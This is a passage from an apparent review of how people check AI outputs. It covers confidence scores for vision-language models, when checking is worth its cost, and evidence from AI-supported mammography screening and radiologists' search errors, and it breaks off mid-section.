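The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's answer probabilities with and without the image is 0 when the two distributions are identical and, with entropy in bits, 1 when they don't overlap. Suppose that without the image a model gives "2" legs a probability of 98% and "3" a probability of 2%. If adding the image of the three-legged peacock only changes these to 96% and 4%, the divergence is about 0.003. If it changes them to 20% and 80%, the divergence is about 0.54. Token probability would make the wrong answer look safer than the right one (96% against 80%), but the low divergence would flag the wrong one.

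In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) built this idea into a trained confidence score called blind-image contrastive ranking (BICR). A small network takes the model's internal state just before the model starts to answer and predicts whether the answer will be correct. During training, the network also receives the internal state that the same question produces with a black image. For questions the model answered correctly, the network is penalized unless its score with the real image exceeds its score with the black one by a set margin. After training, the network needs only the internal state from the real image, so the comparison adds no computation at the time of use.

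The researchers trained BICR on 20,000 everyday image questions for each of five open models with 4.5 to 27 billion active parameters. They tested it on about 30,500 questions from seven datasets, including medical images and financial charts. BICR's average ECE was 7.1% and its average AUROC was 0.786, compared with 27.5% and 0.656 for stated confidence. Most of this gain came from reading the internal state, since a similar network trained without the black images reached 9.3% and 0.766. Outsiders can't use BICR on closed models because they can't read those models' internal states.

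In a separate test, the black images helped most with wrong answers to which the model had given a probability above 0.8 and whose first token stayed the same when the researchers swapped the image for a random one. These errors occurred on 4–14% of the test questions, depending on the model. Stated confidence in them averaged between 0.77 and 0.92. BICR's average was 0.44–0.49 for four of the models, but 0.71 for LLaVA-NeXT-13B.

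### Where the comparison fails

The comparison shows whether the image changed the answer, but a reviewer wants to know whether the answer is right. The peacock illustrates all four combinations:

| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer without the image | An ordinary peacock, "2" | A three-legged peacock, "2" |
| Different answer without the image | A three-legged peacock, "3" | A three-legged peacock, "4" |

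The upper left cell is a false alarm, and it can be a large one. In the image-swap test, answers that kept the same first token were more often right than the others: 73.5% against 65.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B, and 71.1% against 59.0% for Gemma-3-27B. Many questions have a usual answer because that answer is usually correct. (Some of these answers may also have survived by luck. "No" is the right answer to "Is there a giraffe?" for most pairs of images.)

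In the lower right cell, the model used the image but misread it, so a large change in the answer would be falsely reassuring. This is a serious gap because misperception was the most common kind of confident error in Xiao and colleagues' sample.

Researchers disagree about which result should cause concern. Xiao and colleagues treat a large change as a sign that the model is relying on the image. *Vision-Language Introspection* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats a large divergence as a warning that the prior and the image conflict, and uses it to trigger a correction. The full method reduced LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on the MMHal-Bench test from 58.3% to 45.6%, but it also altered the model's internal states, so this result alone doesn't validate the warning. Both readings are reasonable, because a large change shows that the image mattered but not whether the model understood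 it.

False alarms are especially troublesome in screening, where most cases are normal. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 scans are normal. A model calls 930 scans normal, including 40 abnormal ones, and wrongly calls 10 normal scans abnormal, so it makes 50 errors. If it always answers "normal" when the scan is missing, the comparison flags all 930 "normal" answers. The reviewer then has to check almost every scan, and only 4.3% of the flagged answers are wrong, slightly less than the 5% error rate for all 1,000. Ranking the flagged answers by how far the probabilities moved might help, but a plainly normal scan wouldn't move them much either.

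## Whether checking typical outputs less is a rational use of effort

A reviewer who can't check everything, and has no score that reliably picks out the errors, will probably check the outputs that look odd and skim the ones that look normal. This may be sensible if normal-looking outputs are nearly always right, because every check takes time that the reviewer could spend on something else.

### When a check is worth its cost

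Let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong, *r* the probability that a check corrects an error if there is one, and *L* the loss from an error that nobody corrects. If a check costs *c*, it is worth making when:

**p · r · L > c**

In the escape-rate formula's terms, *r* is *d* · *o*, the chance that a reviewer who checks a wrong output sees the mismatch and acts on it.

Suppose that a check takes 2 units of effort (*c*), an uncorrected error does harm equivalent to 100 units (*L*), and a check corrects 60% of errors (*r*). Checking an odd output with a 20% chance of being wrong prevents an expected 0.20 × 0.6 × 100 = 12 units of harm, which is well worth the effort. Checking a typical output with a 1% chance of being wrong prevents only 0.6 units, which is less than the effort it takes. Checking is worthwhile when the probability of error exceeds *c* ÷ (*r* · *L*), or about 3.3%.

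If prior-driven errors raise a typical output's chance of being wrong to 5%, the check saves 3 and is worth making. The table applies these invented figures to 1,000 outputs, of which 100 look odd and 900 look typical.

| Typical outputs that are wrong | Reviewer checks | Errors in total | Errors corrected | Escape rate | Loss prevented minus cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Odd outputs only | 29 | 12 | 59% | 1,000 |
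| 1% | Everything | 29 | 17.4 | 40% | −260 |
| 5% | Odd outputs only | 65 | 12 | 82% | 1,000 |
| 5% | Everything | 65 | 39 | 40% | 1,900 |

In the first row, the reviewer lets 59% of the errors through and is still making the best use of their time. So a high escape rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is doing a bad job, because catching more errors might take more effort than it's worth.

The example assumes that a check works equally well on both kinds of output, but the invented figures in the first section implied an *r* of 0.81 for odd errors and only 0.42 for expectation-matching ones. With an *r* of 0.42, checking a typical output with a 5% error probability saves 2.1, barely more than the check costs. In practice *r* may be lower still, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). The harder an error is to see, the less reason a reviewer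 has to look for it, so an institution may get more from making checks better or cheaper than from requiring more of them.

### Rational inattention and the charge of complacency

The economic theory of rational inattention, which Christopher Sims developed in the late 1990s and early 2000s, covers this kind of choice. It assumes that attention takes effort and that people direct it where information is worth the most to them. In the standard version, the effort is proportional to the expected reduction in entropy, or uncertainty. If an output has a 20% chance of being wrong, the entropy of whether it is wrong is 0.72 bits. If the chance is 1%, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, so there is much less to learn from checking.

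The theory implies that someone who is sure enough of the answer does best to act on that expectation without looking at all. A vision-language model does much the same when it reports that a peacock has two legs without counting them, and both the person and the model will be right about nearly every peacock.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a related argument in 2000 about people who monitor automated equipment. Researchers had often inferred complacency from operators' missed faults. Moray and Inagaki objected that an operator with several instruments to watch can look at each one as often as they should and still miss a fault. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out the optimal rate of monitoring and find that the operator looked less often than that.

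*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to determine the best monitoring strategy for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. In its model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constantly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently, but they became more efficient over time, which the paper considers inconsistent with complacency.

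The simple rule above gives a different answer about reliability, because a lower *p* always makes a check less worthwhile. Whether someone counts as complacent can therefore depend on which costs the researcher includes in the model. Moray and Inagaki's point is a good one, but it also applies to anyone defending the reviewer, who would need to know *p* for the unchecked outputs to claim that light checking is optimal.

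### What a normal look says about the risk of error

Judging outputs by their appearance works well for catching odd errors, but a prior-driven error is the usual answer given in an unusual case, so it looks typical. For typical outputs, *p* therefore depends largely on how many cases are unusual, which a reviewer can't tell from the wording.

For example, suppose a model is always right about ordinary cases but wrongly gives the usual answer in 80% of unusual ones. (GPT-5 did about this badly on the edited counting images in PriVE-Bench, although that was a stress test.) If 12 of 1,000 cases are unusual, about 1% of the typical-looking answers are wrong, and if 60 are unusual, almost 5% are wrong. With the costs used earlier, the reviewer should skip the typical-looking answers in the first situation and check them in the second, but those answers would look the same in both.

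A hospital could move from one situation to the other without changing its software, for instance by starting to use a model on referred patients, who have unusual conditions more often than the general population. The loss from each error might also rise, because the unusual cases are often the ones that need treatment.

An average value of *p* can also hide a serious problem. A model that is wrong in 1% of cases may make its errors more or less at random, or it may be wrong about every patient with a particular rare condition, in which case *p* is 100% for those patients.

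### Skipped outputs give no feedback

A reviewer who overestimates *p* will keep checking, find few errors and have a chance to revise the estimate, but one who underestimates it will stop checking and get no further evidence. In the table above, someone who checks only the odd outputs corrects 12 errors whether 1% or 5% of the typical outputs are wrong, so they would not see the difference in their own work. The mistaken estimate can last indefinitely unless someone checks a random sample of the skipped outputs or traces some harm back to an error in them.

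Even a reviewer who checks everything can underestimate *p*. If 5% of typical outputs are wrong and checks catch 60% of those errors, the reviewer finds errors in 3% of typical outputs. By counting the missed errors as correct outputs, the reviewer takes *p* to be 3% and calculates that a check saves 0.03 × 0.6 × 100 = 1.8. That is less than its cost of 2, so the reviewer stops checking, although a check actually saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3.

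People rely less on AI when they see it make more errors. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new tasks that paid $0.50 for a success. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Whether the tool had failed on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference.

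The participants in that experiment learned about every failure. In ordinary review, people learn only about errors that someone notices, and an error that passes as correct makes the tool look more reliable. If reviewers respond as Anthis and colleagues' participants did, they will trust a model whose errors look normal more than an equally inaccurate model whose errors look odd.

### When somebody else bears the loss

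The rule describes what an institution should do, but the consequences may be different for the reviewer. Suppose a missed error does 100 units of harm to a patient but only 10 to the reviewer, through possible blame. Checking even an unusual output with a 20% error probability is then worth only 1.2 units to the reviewer, which is less than the effort it takes. Skipping the check can therefore be rational for the reviewer even though it is bad for the patient.

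People's accounts of checking AI output suggest that personal stakes matter. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,503 US adults that Google and the Ad Council Research Institute conducted in May 2025. One open question was whether people check results from generative AI and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers, 75% said they checked at least sometimes and 24% said they rarely or never did.

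Many people said they checked because they didn't trust the AI or knew it made mistakes. Others mentioned work, clients or the embarrassment of passing on something wrong. "Always as I am responsible for the results," one wrote. People who didn't check often said the task was unimportant, they trusted the AI, or checking would defeat the purpose of using it. One explained, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

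Some respondents checked at first and then stopped as they came to trust the results. A rational person would do this after finding that the AI was accurate, but so would someone who had failed to notice its errors, and the survey doesn't show which happened.

About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted what they already knew. This habit would let through errors that match expectations. The true share could be much higher, since the question didn't ask about this habit specifically. The answers were also self-reported, and some people may have overstated how much they check.

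### When one error recurs in many outputs

The rule treats each output separately, but a model may make the same mistake for thousands of users. Finding that mistake once is then worth more than a single correction, if the reviewer reports it and somebody fixes the cause.

In the original example, checking a typical output with a 1% error probability saved 0.6 and cost 2. If each correction also fixed the same error in three other outputs, the check would save 2.4 and become worthwhile. A reviewer has little reason to count those other outputs, because they concern other people's patients or clients. So reviewers may check too little as a group, even if each makes a sensible decision about their own work.

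Lighter checking may still be rational despite these objections, but it needs a good estimate of risk, feedback from the cases that get less attention, and somebody who takes account of the full loss. Breast cancer screening has come closer to meeting those conditions than most uses of AI.

### MASAI: one radiologist for most scans and two for the riskiest

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), although very few of the women screened have cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds that the evidence of benefit from AI assistance with perceptual tasks is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy. Most of that evidence for breast screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial.

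The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readings. In the AI-supported group, the Transpara system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 to 10 the software could also mark suspicious areas. The researchers told the radiologists to look at the images without the marks first.

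*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

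| | AI-supported screening | Two readings without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that giving some cases less human attention is always negligent.

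When planning the trial, the researchers weighed workload against missed cancers and decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its target, but it didn't establish that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers.

The gain in sensitivity also comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. Based on the published rates, the AI-supported group had about 11 fewer interval cancers than the other group (82 versus 93) and 76 more cancers found at screening. Some of those 76 may never have caused symptoms, and finding those would raise the measured sensitivity without helping the women. However, Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, which are the clearest candidates for overdiagnosis.

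MASAI tested several changes together, so it can't show how much the allocation of readings contributed. The extra cancers may have been found because of the marks or the second readings of high-risk scans, while single reading of the other scans may have made little difference or even missed a few.

Hernström and colleagues also expected the visible scores to influence the radiologists. They call this a "beneficial bias", in which a low score should discourage false alarms and a high one should encourage a closer look. But a low score could also lead a radiologist to dismiss a real cancer. Invasive lobular cancers, which can be subtle on a mammogram, were the one main type that radiologists found less often with AI support (31, against 40 without it). The numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance, and an earlier study didn't find that these cancers tend to get low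 scores.

### PRAIM: faster reading of scans tagged as normal

The German PRAIM study came closer to testing what happens when software labels a case as normal for reviewers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each woman's scan, and each could choose whether to use AI-supported viewing software. The software tagged more than half of the scans as "normal". It also had a "safety net" that alerted radiologists if they had judged a scan clear but the software had rated it highly suspicious.

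With AI support, radiologists found an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. They accepted the safety-net alert in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for scans the AI tagged as normal and 30 seconds for scans with neither a tag nor an alert.

Spending less time on scans that the AI classes as normal looks reasonable. Across both groups, about one in 5,800 of these scans led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 70 of the rest. If a full reading takes the same effort for any scan, the case for doing one is much weaker when the AI has classed the scan as normal.

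But those figures count only the cancers somebody found. Among the scans classed as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women with AI support and 25 in 107,164 women without it. At the rate without AI support, they would have found about 36 in the AI-supported group. Radiologists who saw the "normal" tag may have missed some cancers they would otherwise have caught. The difference could also come from chance or from how radiologists chose which scans to read with the AI.

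That choice was a serious complication. Some radiologists read the scans tagged as normal in the AI software and then switched to other software for the rest. The researchers had to change their planned analysis and used statistical weighting to make the groups comparable. Their checks supported the main result, but PRAIM is still weaker evidence than a randomised trial. (The software's maker, Vara, is also among the authors' affiliations.)

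Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, only slightly below the 17.6% gain they observed. This is weaker support for skipping those scans than it appears, because the calculation subtracts only the cancers that radiologists found in them and can't include any they missed. A reviewer's estimate has the same gap if the reviewer never learns about the errors that got through. The study had not yet reported interval cancers, which would help to fill that gap.

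### A tested risk score and a normal appearance

A radiologist who spends less time on a mammogram with a low score and a doctor who skims a normal-sounding draft report are both checking less, but they have very different evidence that the risk is low.

Transpara calculates its score from the mammogram. According to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, its developers used images with biopsy results, including earlier mammograms on which radiologists had overlooked a visible cancer. The doctor with the draft report, by contrast, judges only the wording, and "a normal adult chest" reads the same whether the model examined the ribs or just wrote what is usual.

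Researchers also learned from interval cancers what happened to women whom screening had cleared, including those with low scores. In daily work, radiologists get quick feedback mostly on the women they recall, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that this may have increased their trust in the AI during the trial. A doctor who approves draft reports usually does not learn what happened to patients whose reports looked normal unless the hospital follows them up.

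The amount of checking also differed. A radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, including those with the lowest scores, so *s* in the escape-rate formula stayed close to 1. The trial supports replacing two readings with one for most women, but not skimming a draft without opening the scan, which amounts to no reading at all.

Even a tested score can miss the errors that matter most here. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87–90% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, but only 45% of interval cancers. Many of the remaining interval cancers may have been impossible to see at the time, since only about 20–30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Still, the score was much better at flagging cancers radiologists had caught than those they hadn't.

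*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* found that a newer version of the software gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but still to about 45% of interval cancers. Anyone who had tested the update only on cancers that radiologists had already found would have seen a clear improvement without learning that the software was no better at flagging cancers the radiologists had missed.

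## How image readers stop searching too early

A radiologist checking a scan has to decide when to stop looking, and nothing in the image marks that point. If they have found nothing so far, the scan may be normal or may contain an abnormality they haven't found yet. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found that experts in the English breast screening programme took a median of 36 seconds to read each woman's mammograms.

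They use a model by the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues to explain how such a search ends. After a first glance at the whole image, the reader picks an area and judges whether the evidence for cancer there exceeds a decision criterion. If it doesn't, the reader moves on to another area, and continues until the search reaches a quitting threshold. So a reader can miss a cancer by quitting before reaching it, or by reaching it and judging the evidence too weak. Both kinds of miss lower *d* in the escape-rate formula.

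### Missing a second abnormality after finding the first

Radiologists noticed in the 1960s that a reader who has found one abnormality is more likely to miss another. They called this satisfaction of search because they thought the reader was satisfied after finding something and stopped looking.

Berbaum and colleagues set the standard for testing this effect in 1990. They took chest X-rays that showed a real abnormality and added a simulated nodule to a copy of each. Radiologists who read both versions detected the original abnormality less well when the nodule was present, although the abnormality was just as visible. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) report in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* that such misses can account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error.

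In 1991 Berbaum and colleagues timed the readings and found that radiologists spent about as long on the X-rays with an added nodule as on those without. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* takes this as proof that readers do not stop early. (Not everyone has followed: *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a review for radiologists from 2026, still describes the effect as "premature termination after the first finding".)

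Total reading time is a poor test of whether readers stop searching too early, because they spend some of it examining and reporting the nodule. In a 2013 study of chest CT, Berbaum's group separated the slices that contained the nodule from the rest. Readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with the nodule and 12 seconds less on the others, so they cut short the search for anything else.

Two other explanations don't require the reader to stop early. According to the perceptual-set theory, finding one target prepares people to see similar ones and makes them worse at seeing different ones. In a simulated baggage search, people missed fewer second items when the two were alike, but they still missed some when the items were identical. Under the resource-depletion theory, the first target uses up attention and memory. In support, Cain and Mitroff found that people missed fewer second targets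 if the first one disappeared from the screen once they found it. In radiology, readers' eyes have usually rested on the abnormality they missed, which early stopping alone can't explain.

*Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for early stopping. The researchers hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and asked people to find them all, allowing an average of 30 seconds per picture. Each picture contained an obvious face, a faint one, both or neither. Sixty people without medical training found 58% of the faint faces when they appeared alone and 48% when the same picture also had an obvious face. Eighteen radiologists recruited at a congress in Vienna found 69% and 50%.

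The untrained participants searched for 16.5 seconds before giving up when a picture contained only a faint face and they missed it, but for only 12.8 seconds when they found an obvious face and missed the faint one. People who stopped sooner after finding an obvious face tended to show a larger satisfaction-of-search effect, although the correlation was modest (−0.32).

Some of this stopping was reasonable. Of the 60 pictures in the main session, 36 had an obvious face, and 12 of those also had a faint one. Of the 24 without an obvious face, 12 had a faint one. A faint face was therefore less likely in a picture with an obvious face (one in three) than in a picture without one (one in two). The researchers didn't tell participants these proportions, but someone who sensed them would have had less reason to keep looking after finding an obvious face. In a hospital, finding one problem may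 instead make a second more likely. For example, a patient with one fracture after a car crash is more likely than most people to have another.

### How well the effect has held up

The pattern in Berbaum's early experiments has not held up well in later ones. In the early studies, which used film, the added nodule reduced correct detections but left false alarms unchanged, which points to a loss of ability. Later studies with digital chest X-rays more often found that correct detections and false alarms fell together, because readers had become more reluctant to report anything. Adamo and colleagues could not say why the pattern changed.

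Psychologists also overstated the effect in their own experiments, which mostly used simple shapes. They compared how often people found a target on its own with how often people found whichever target came second. But people tend to find the easier target first, so the second one is harder on average even if finding the first does no harm. On one set of data, the usual calculation gave an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 1.63, and a method that avoids this bias gave 0.95. Hollingworth and colleagues applied a similar correction. After finding an obvious face, their untrained participants found 46% of the faint ones, compared with the 55% that the corrected calculation predicted.

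The measured size of the effect can depend as much on the choice of baseline as on the search itself. In *Great expectations*, two groups given different initial instructions were about equally good at finding both targets in a picture, but the measured effect differed between them because it also depends on how well people find single targets. The effect appears to be real, but a single figure for its size would not mean much.

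### When targets are rare

The prevalence effect has a clearer theory behind it. Signal detection theory treats the reader as weighing evidence that is never conclusive. Let *p* be the share of images that contain a target. Reporting a target makes sense when the expected cost of staying silent exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, this happens when the evidence is more than β times as likely to come from an image with a target as from one without, where:

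**β = ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)**

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the optimal β is 1 when half the images contain a target and 99 when 1% do. A reader who uses a β of 99 will miss many targets.

The table shows what happens to an ideal reader for whom the evidence from images with and without a target differs by two standard deviations on average (a *d′* of 2).

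| Images with a target | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | β | Targets missed | False alarms among images without a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 1% | Same | 99 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 20 times | 5 | 42% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 99 times | 1 | 16% | 16% |

The reader in the second row misses nine targets out of ten, but is using the right criterion if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. In cancer screening a miss is far worse, because it can give a cancer years to grow, while a false alarm brings worry and more tests. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the reader should be as ready to report a target at 1% prevalence as they would be at 50% if the two errors were equally bad. That would give one healthy person in six a false alarm, which few screening programmes would accept. The right criterion therefore depends on how much worse a miss is judged to be,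 and the programme ought to make that judgement openly. A radiologist left to make it alone may weigh false alarms too heavily, because they come to light within weeks, while misses may take years.

In laboratory experiments, people miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether this happens in real breast screening in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory, where the prevalence was 50%.

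The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. False alarms were less common in the clinic (20% versus 27%), but that difference could be due to chance.

A shift in the criterion probably explains only part of this. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, if the laboratory readers had become cautious enough to cut their false alarms from 27% to 20%, they would have missed about 17% of the cancers, still 13 percentage points below the miss rate in the clinic. The radiologists may have ended their searches sooner in the clinic, where they had real work to get through. With only 50 cancers, chance may also have contributed. The laboratory readers also knew they were in a study, so prevalence was not the only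 difference between the settings. Evans and colleagues accept this limitation and argue that a real clinic could never have run at 50% prevalence without its radiologists noticing. Experiments by Gur and colleagues, conducted entirely in a laboratory, support the narrower claim that prevalence shifts the criterion. Prevalence changed readers' confidence ratings but not how well they ranked cases.

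Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had three radiologists reread 758 mammograms from Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden, half of them from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years. When radiologists first read these scans in ordinary screening, sensitivity was 61% and specificity 98%, compared with 81% and 67% in the study. Nobody had told the study's readers how many cancers to expect, but the researchers think the readers gradually realised that there were a lot. Prevalence wasn't the only difference, because the original radiologists could also see biopsy histories and any symptoms the women had reported.

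### Late in the shift

Radiologists seem to make serious errors more often towards the end of long shifts. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten residents who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. In 2% of reports from the last two hours, senior readers' final interpretations differed from the residents' in ways that could affect the patient, compared with 1% of earlier reports. Hanna and colleagues found a pattern in the same direction in 2.9 million examinations. Neither study assigned cases at random, so the late cases may also have been harder.

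In programmes where two people read every scan, both normally go through a batch in the same order. If attention fades during a session, they would both be least alert for the same women. A simple remedy would be to have the second reader work through the batch in the opposite order. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested this by randomising 37,688 batches from 1,194,147 women at 46 English screening centres.

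Reversing the order made no detectable difference. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference (−0.02 to 0.04 percentage points) excludes the gain the researchers had hoped for, which was one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 points. The two readers also didn't disagree more often, as they should have if each was catching what the other had missed. But the median batch had only 35 women, which takes about 20 minutes to read at 36 seconds each, and second readers at 30 of the centres could see the first reader's decision.

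The 2024 paper used the same trial to study longer stretches of reading, up to 200 women after an expert's last break of at least 20 minutes. Cancer detection did not change significantly. The share of women recalled for tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th woman, and the average reading time fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The paper concludes that experts should be free to read long sessions without interruption.

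That conclusion is slightly stronger than the data justify. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five women whose images were read. Over 200 women, this compounds to about 8% fewer cancers detected, with a confidence interval from 21% fewer to 3% more. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found a significant decline of 5% over the first 100 cases. The English estimate over the same number of cases is about 4%, so the two results differ more in statistical significance than in size.

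In both countries, false alarms fell much more than detections did. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers stop searching sooner and demand stronger evidence as a session goes on, just as they do when targets are rare. Breaks partly reverse this shift. The shift may not count as fatigue, since most of the recalls that readers stopped making were unnecessary.

### What AI marks do to the search

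An AI system can change both where a reader looks and when the reader stops. *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a 2025 eye-tracking study published in *Radiology*. Twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without AI support. With AI, they detected cancer more accurately overall and looked longer at the areas that contained real lesions. Their average reading time, sensitivity and specificity didn't change detectably.

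Jessie Gommers, a joint first author, said that a low AI score probably reassured the radiologists and let them move faster through clearly normal cases, while a high score made them look again. This uses time well if the score is right, and PRAIM's radiologists similarly moved faster through scans tagged as normal. But paying more attention to the AI's marks leaves less for everything else, and an average over mostly correct marks can't show whether readers miss a cancer the AI didn't mark.

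Templates can narrow a reader's search even without AI. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists’ Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eye movements of six residents and two medical students as they reported on 35 chest X-rays. The readers first wrote in free text, then filled in a template, and finally corrected a template that an AI had filled in. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, in this case with the majority verdict of six experts. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement.

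| | Free text | Empty template | AI-filled template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts (κ) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Reporting time per X-ray | 88 s | 37 s | 25 s |
| Gaze on the X-ray, novices | 28.4 s | 16.5 s | 8.8 s |
| Gaze on the X-ray, more experienced readers | 8.1 s | 6.1 s | 6.5 s |

Whether the template was empty or filled in by the AI, readers concentrated on the regions it covered and looked less at the tops of the lungs and at structures outside the heart and lungs. The template had no field for bones or for a collapsed lung, so the accuracy scores couldn't reflect any such findings that readers might have missed by searching more narrowly. Readers were more accurate with the AI's entries than with the empty template, but where they looked did not differ significantly. All readers also saw the same X-rays and used the reporting modes in the same order, so familiarity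 may explain some of the time saved.

The AI alone reached a κ of 0.81, so the readers' corrections did more harm than good on the findings it covered. A reviewer who looks only where the template points will mostly recheck what the AI does best.

The Karolinska readers also reread their 758 mammograms at least six weeks later with an AI set to flag cases as readily as radiologists do in ordinary screening. Specificity rose from 67% to 86%, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, and the average time for the double reading fell from 21 to 13 seconds. The readers made 48 more correct decisions in total but found 23 fewer cancers, missing 39 that they had caught without AI and catching 16 that they had missed.

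Al-Bazzaz and colleagues interpret this as the AI pulling readers towards its own threshold. In ordinary screening, that might be welcome because it would spare many healthy women a recall. But half the women in this study had cancer, and the AI's threshold was set for a population in which very few do. A hospital that sends its high-risk scans to a separate list could create the same mismatch on a smaller scale.

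### From rare cancers to rare AI errors

Reviewers of AI output are looking for errors, and a good system makes errors rare. If the consequences of misses and false alarms stay the same, a fall in the error rate from 5% to 1% raises β about fivefold. If reviewers respond to rare errors as radiologists respond to rare cancers, they will miss a larger share of a better model's errors. Fewer errors may still get through. At hypothetical escape rates of 30% for the worse model and 50% for the better one, the worse model lets through 15 errors per 1,000 outputs and the better one five. This parallel is the best supported because Evans and colleagues observed experts in their normal work, but it is still an inference, since those radiologists were looking for disease rather than mistakes in a draft.

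Satisfaction of search applies less directly to AI drafts. Suppose a draft correctly reports one fracture and omits another. The reader is looking for both, as in Berbaum's experiments, but the AI has already found the first. It is uncertain whether confirming someone else's finding satisfies a reader as much as making one. Adamo and colleagues describe a study in which computer marks on suspicious areas did not affect satisfaction of search, though they cite another study as a possible exception.

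The comparison is even looser when the omitted finding is of a different kind, like the tension pneumothorax that models left out of Shin's nodule work-ups. *How did I miss that?* argues that satisfaction of search is the wrong model for such cases, because satisfaction of search concerns targets the reader is looking for, usually of the same type. Experiments on image search are only an analogy for an error like "basilar ganglia", which a reader can catch without opening the scan.

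The findings on time might also apply to people who approve AI drafts at their own pace. If so, reviewers will correct fewer drafts as a session goes on. In breast screening, recalling fewer patients was mostly a gain because most recalls are false alarms. But a reviewer who rarely changes a correct draft raises few false alarms, so correcting fewer drafts would mainly let more errors through.

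## How experts look at an abnormality and fail to see it

Readers miss some abnormalities that they have looked straight at, as well as some that they never reach because they stop searching early. Psychologists call the first kind looked-but-failed-to-see errors, and giving a reader more time to search won't necessarily prevent them.

### Three kinds of miss

In the 1970s, Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody recorded radiologists' eye movements as they looked for lung nodules on chest X-rays. People see fine detail only close to the point they are looking at, so the recordings showed which nodules a reader could have examined properly. The researchers sorted the missed nodules by how long the reader's gaze had stayed near them. They published these shares in 1978:

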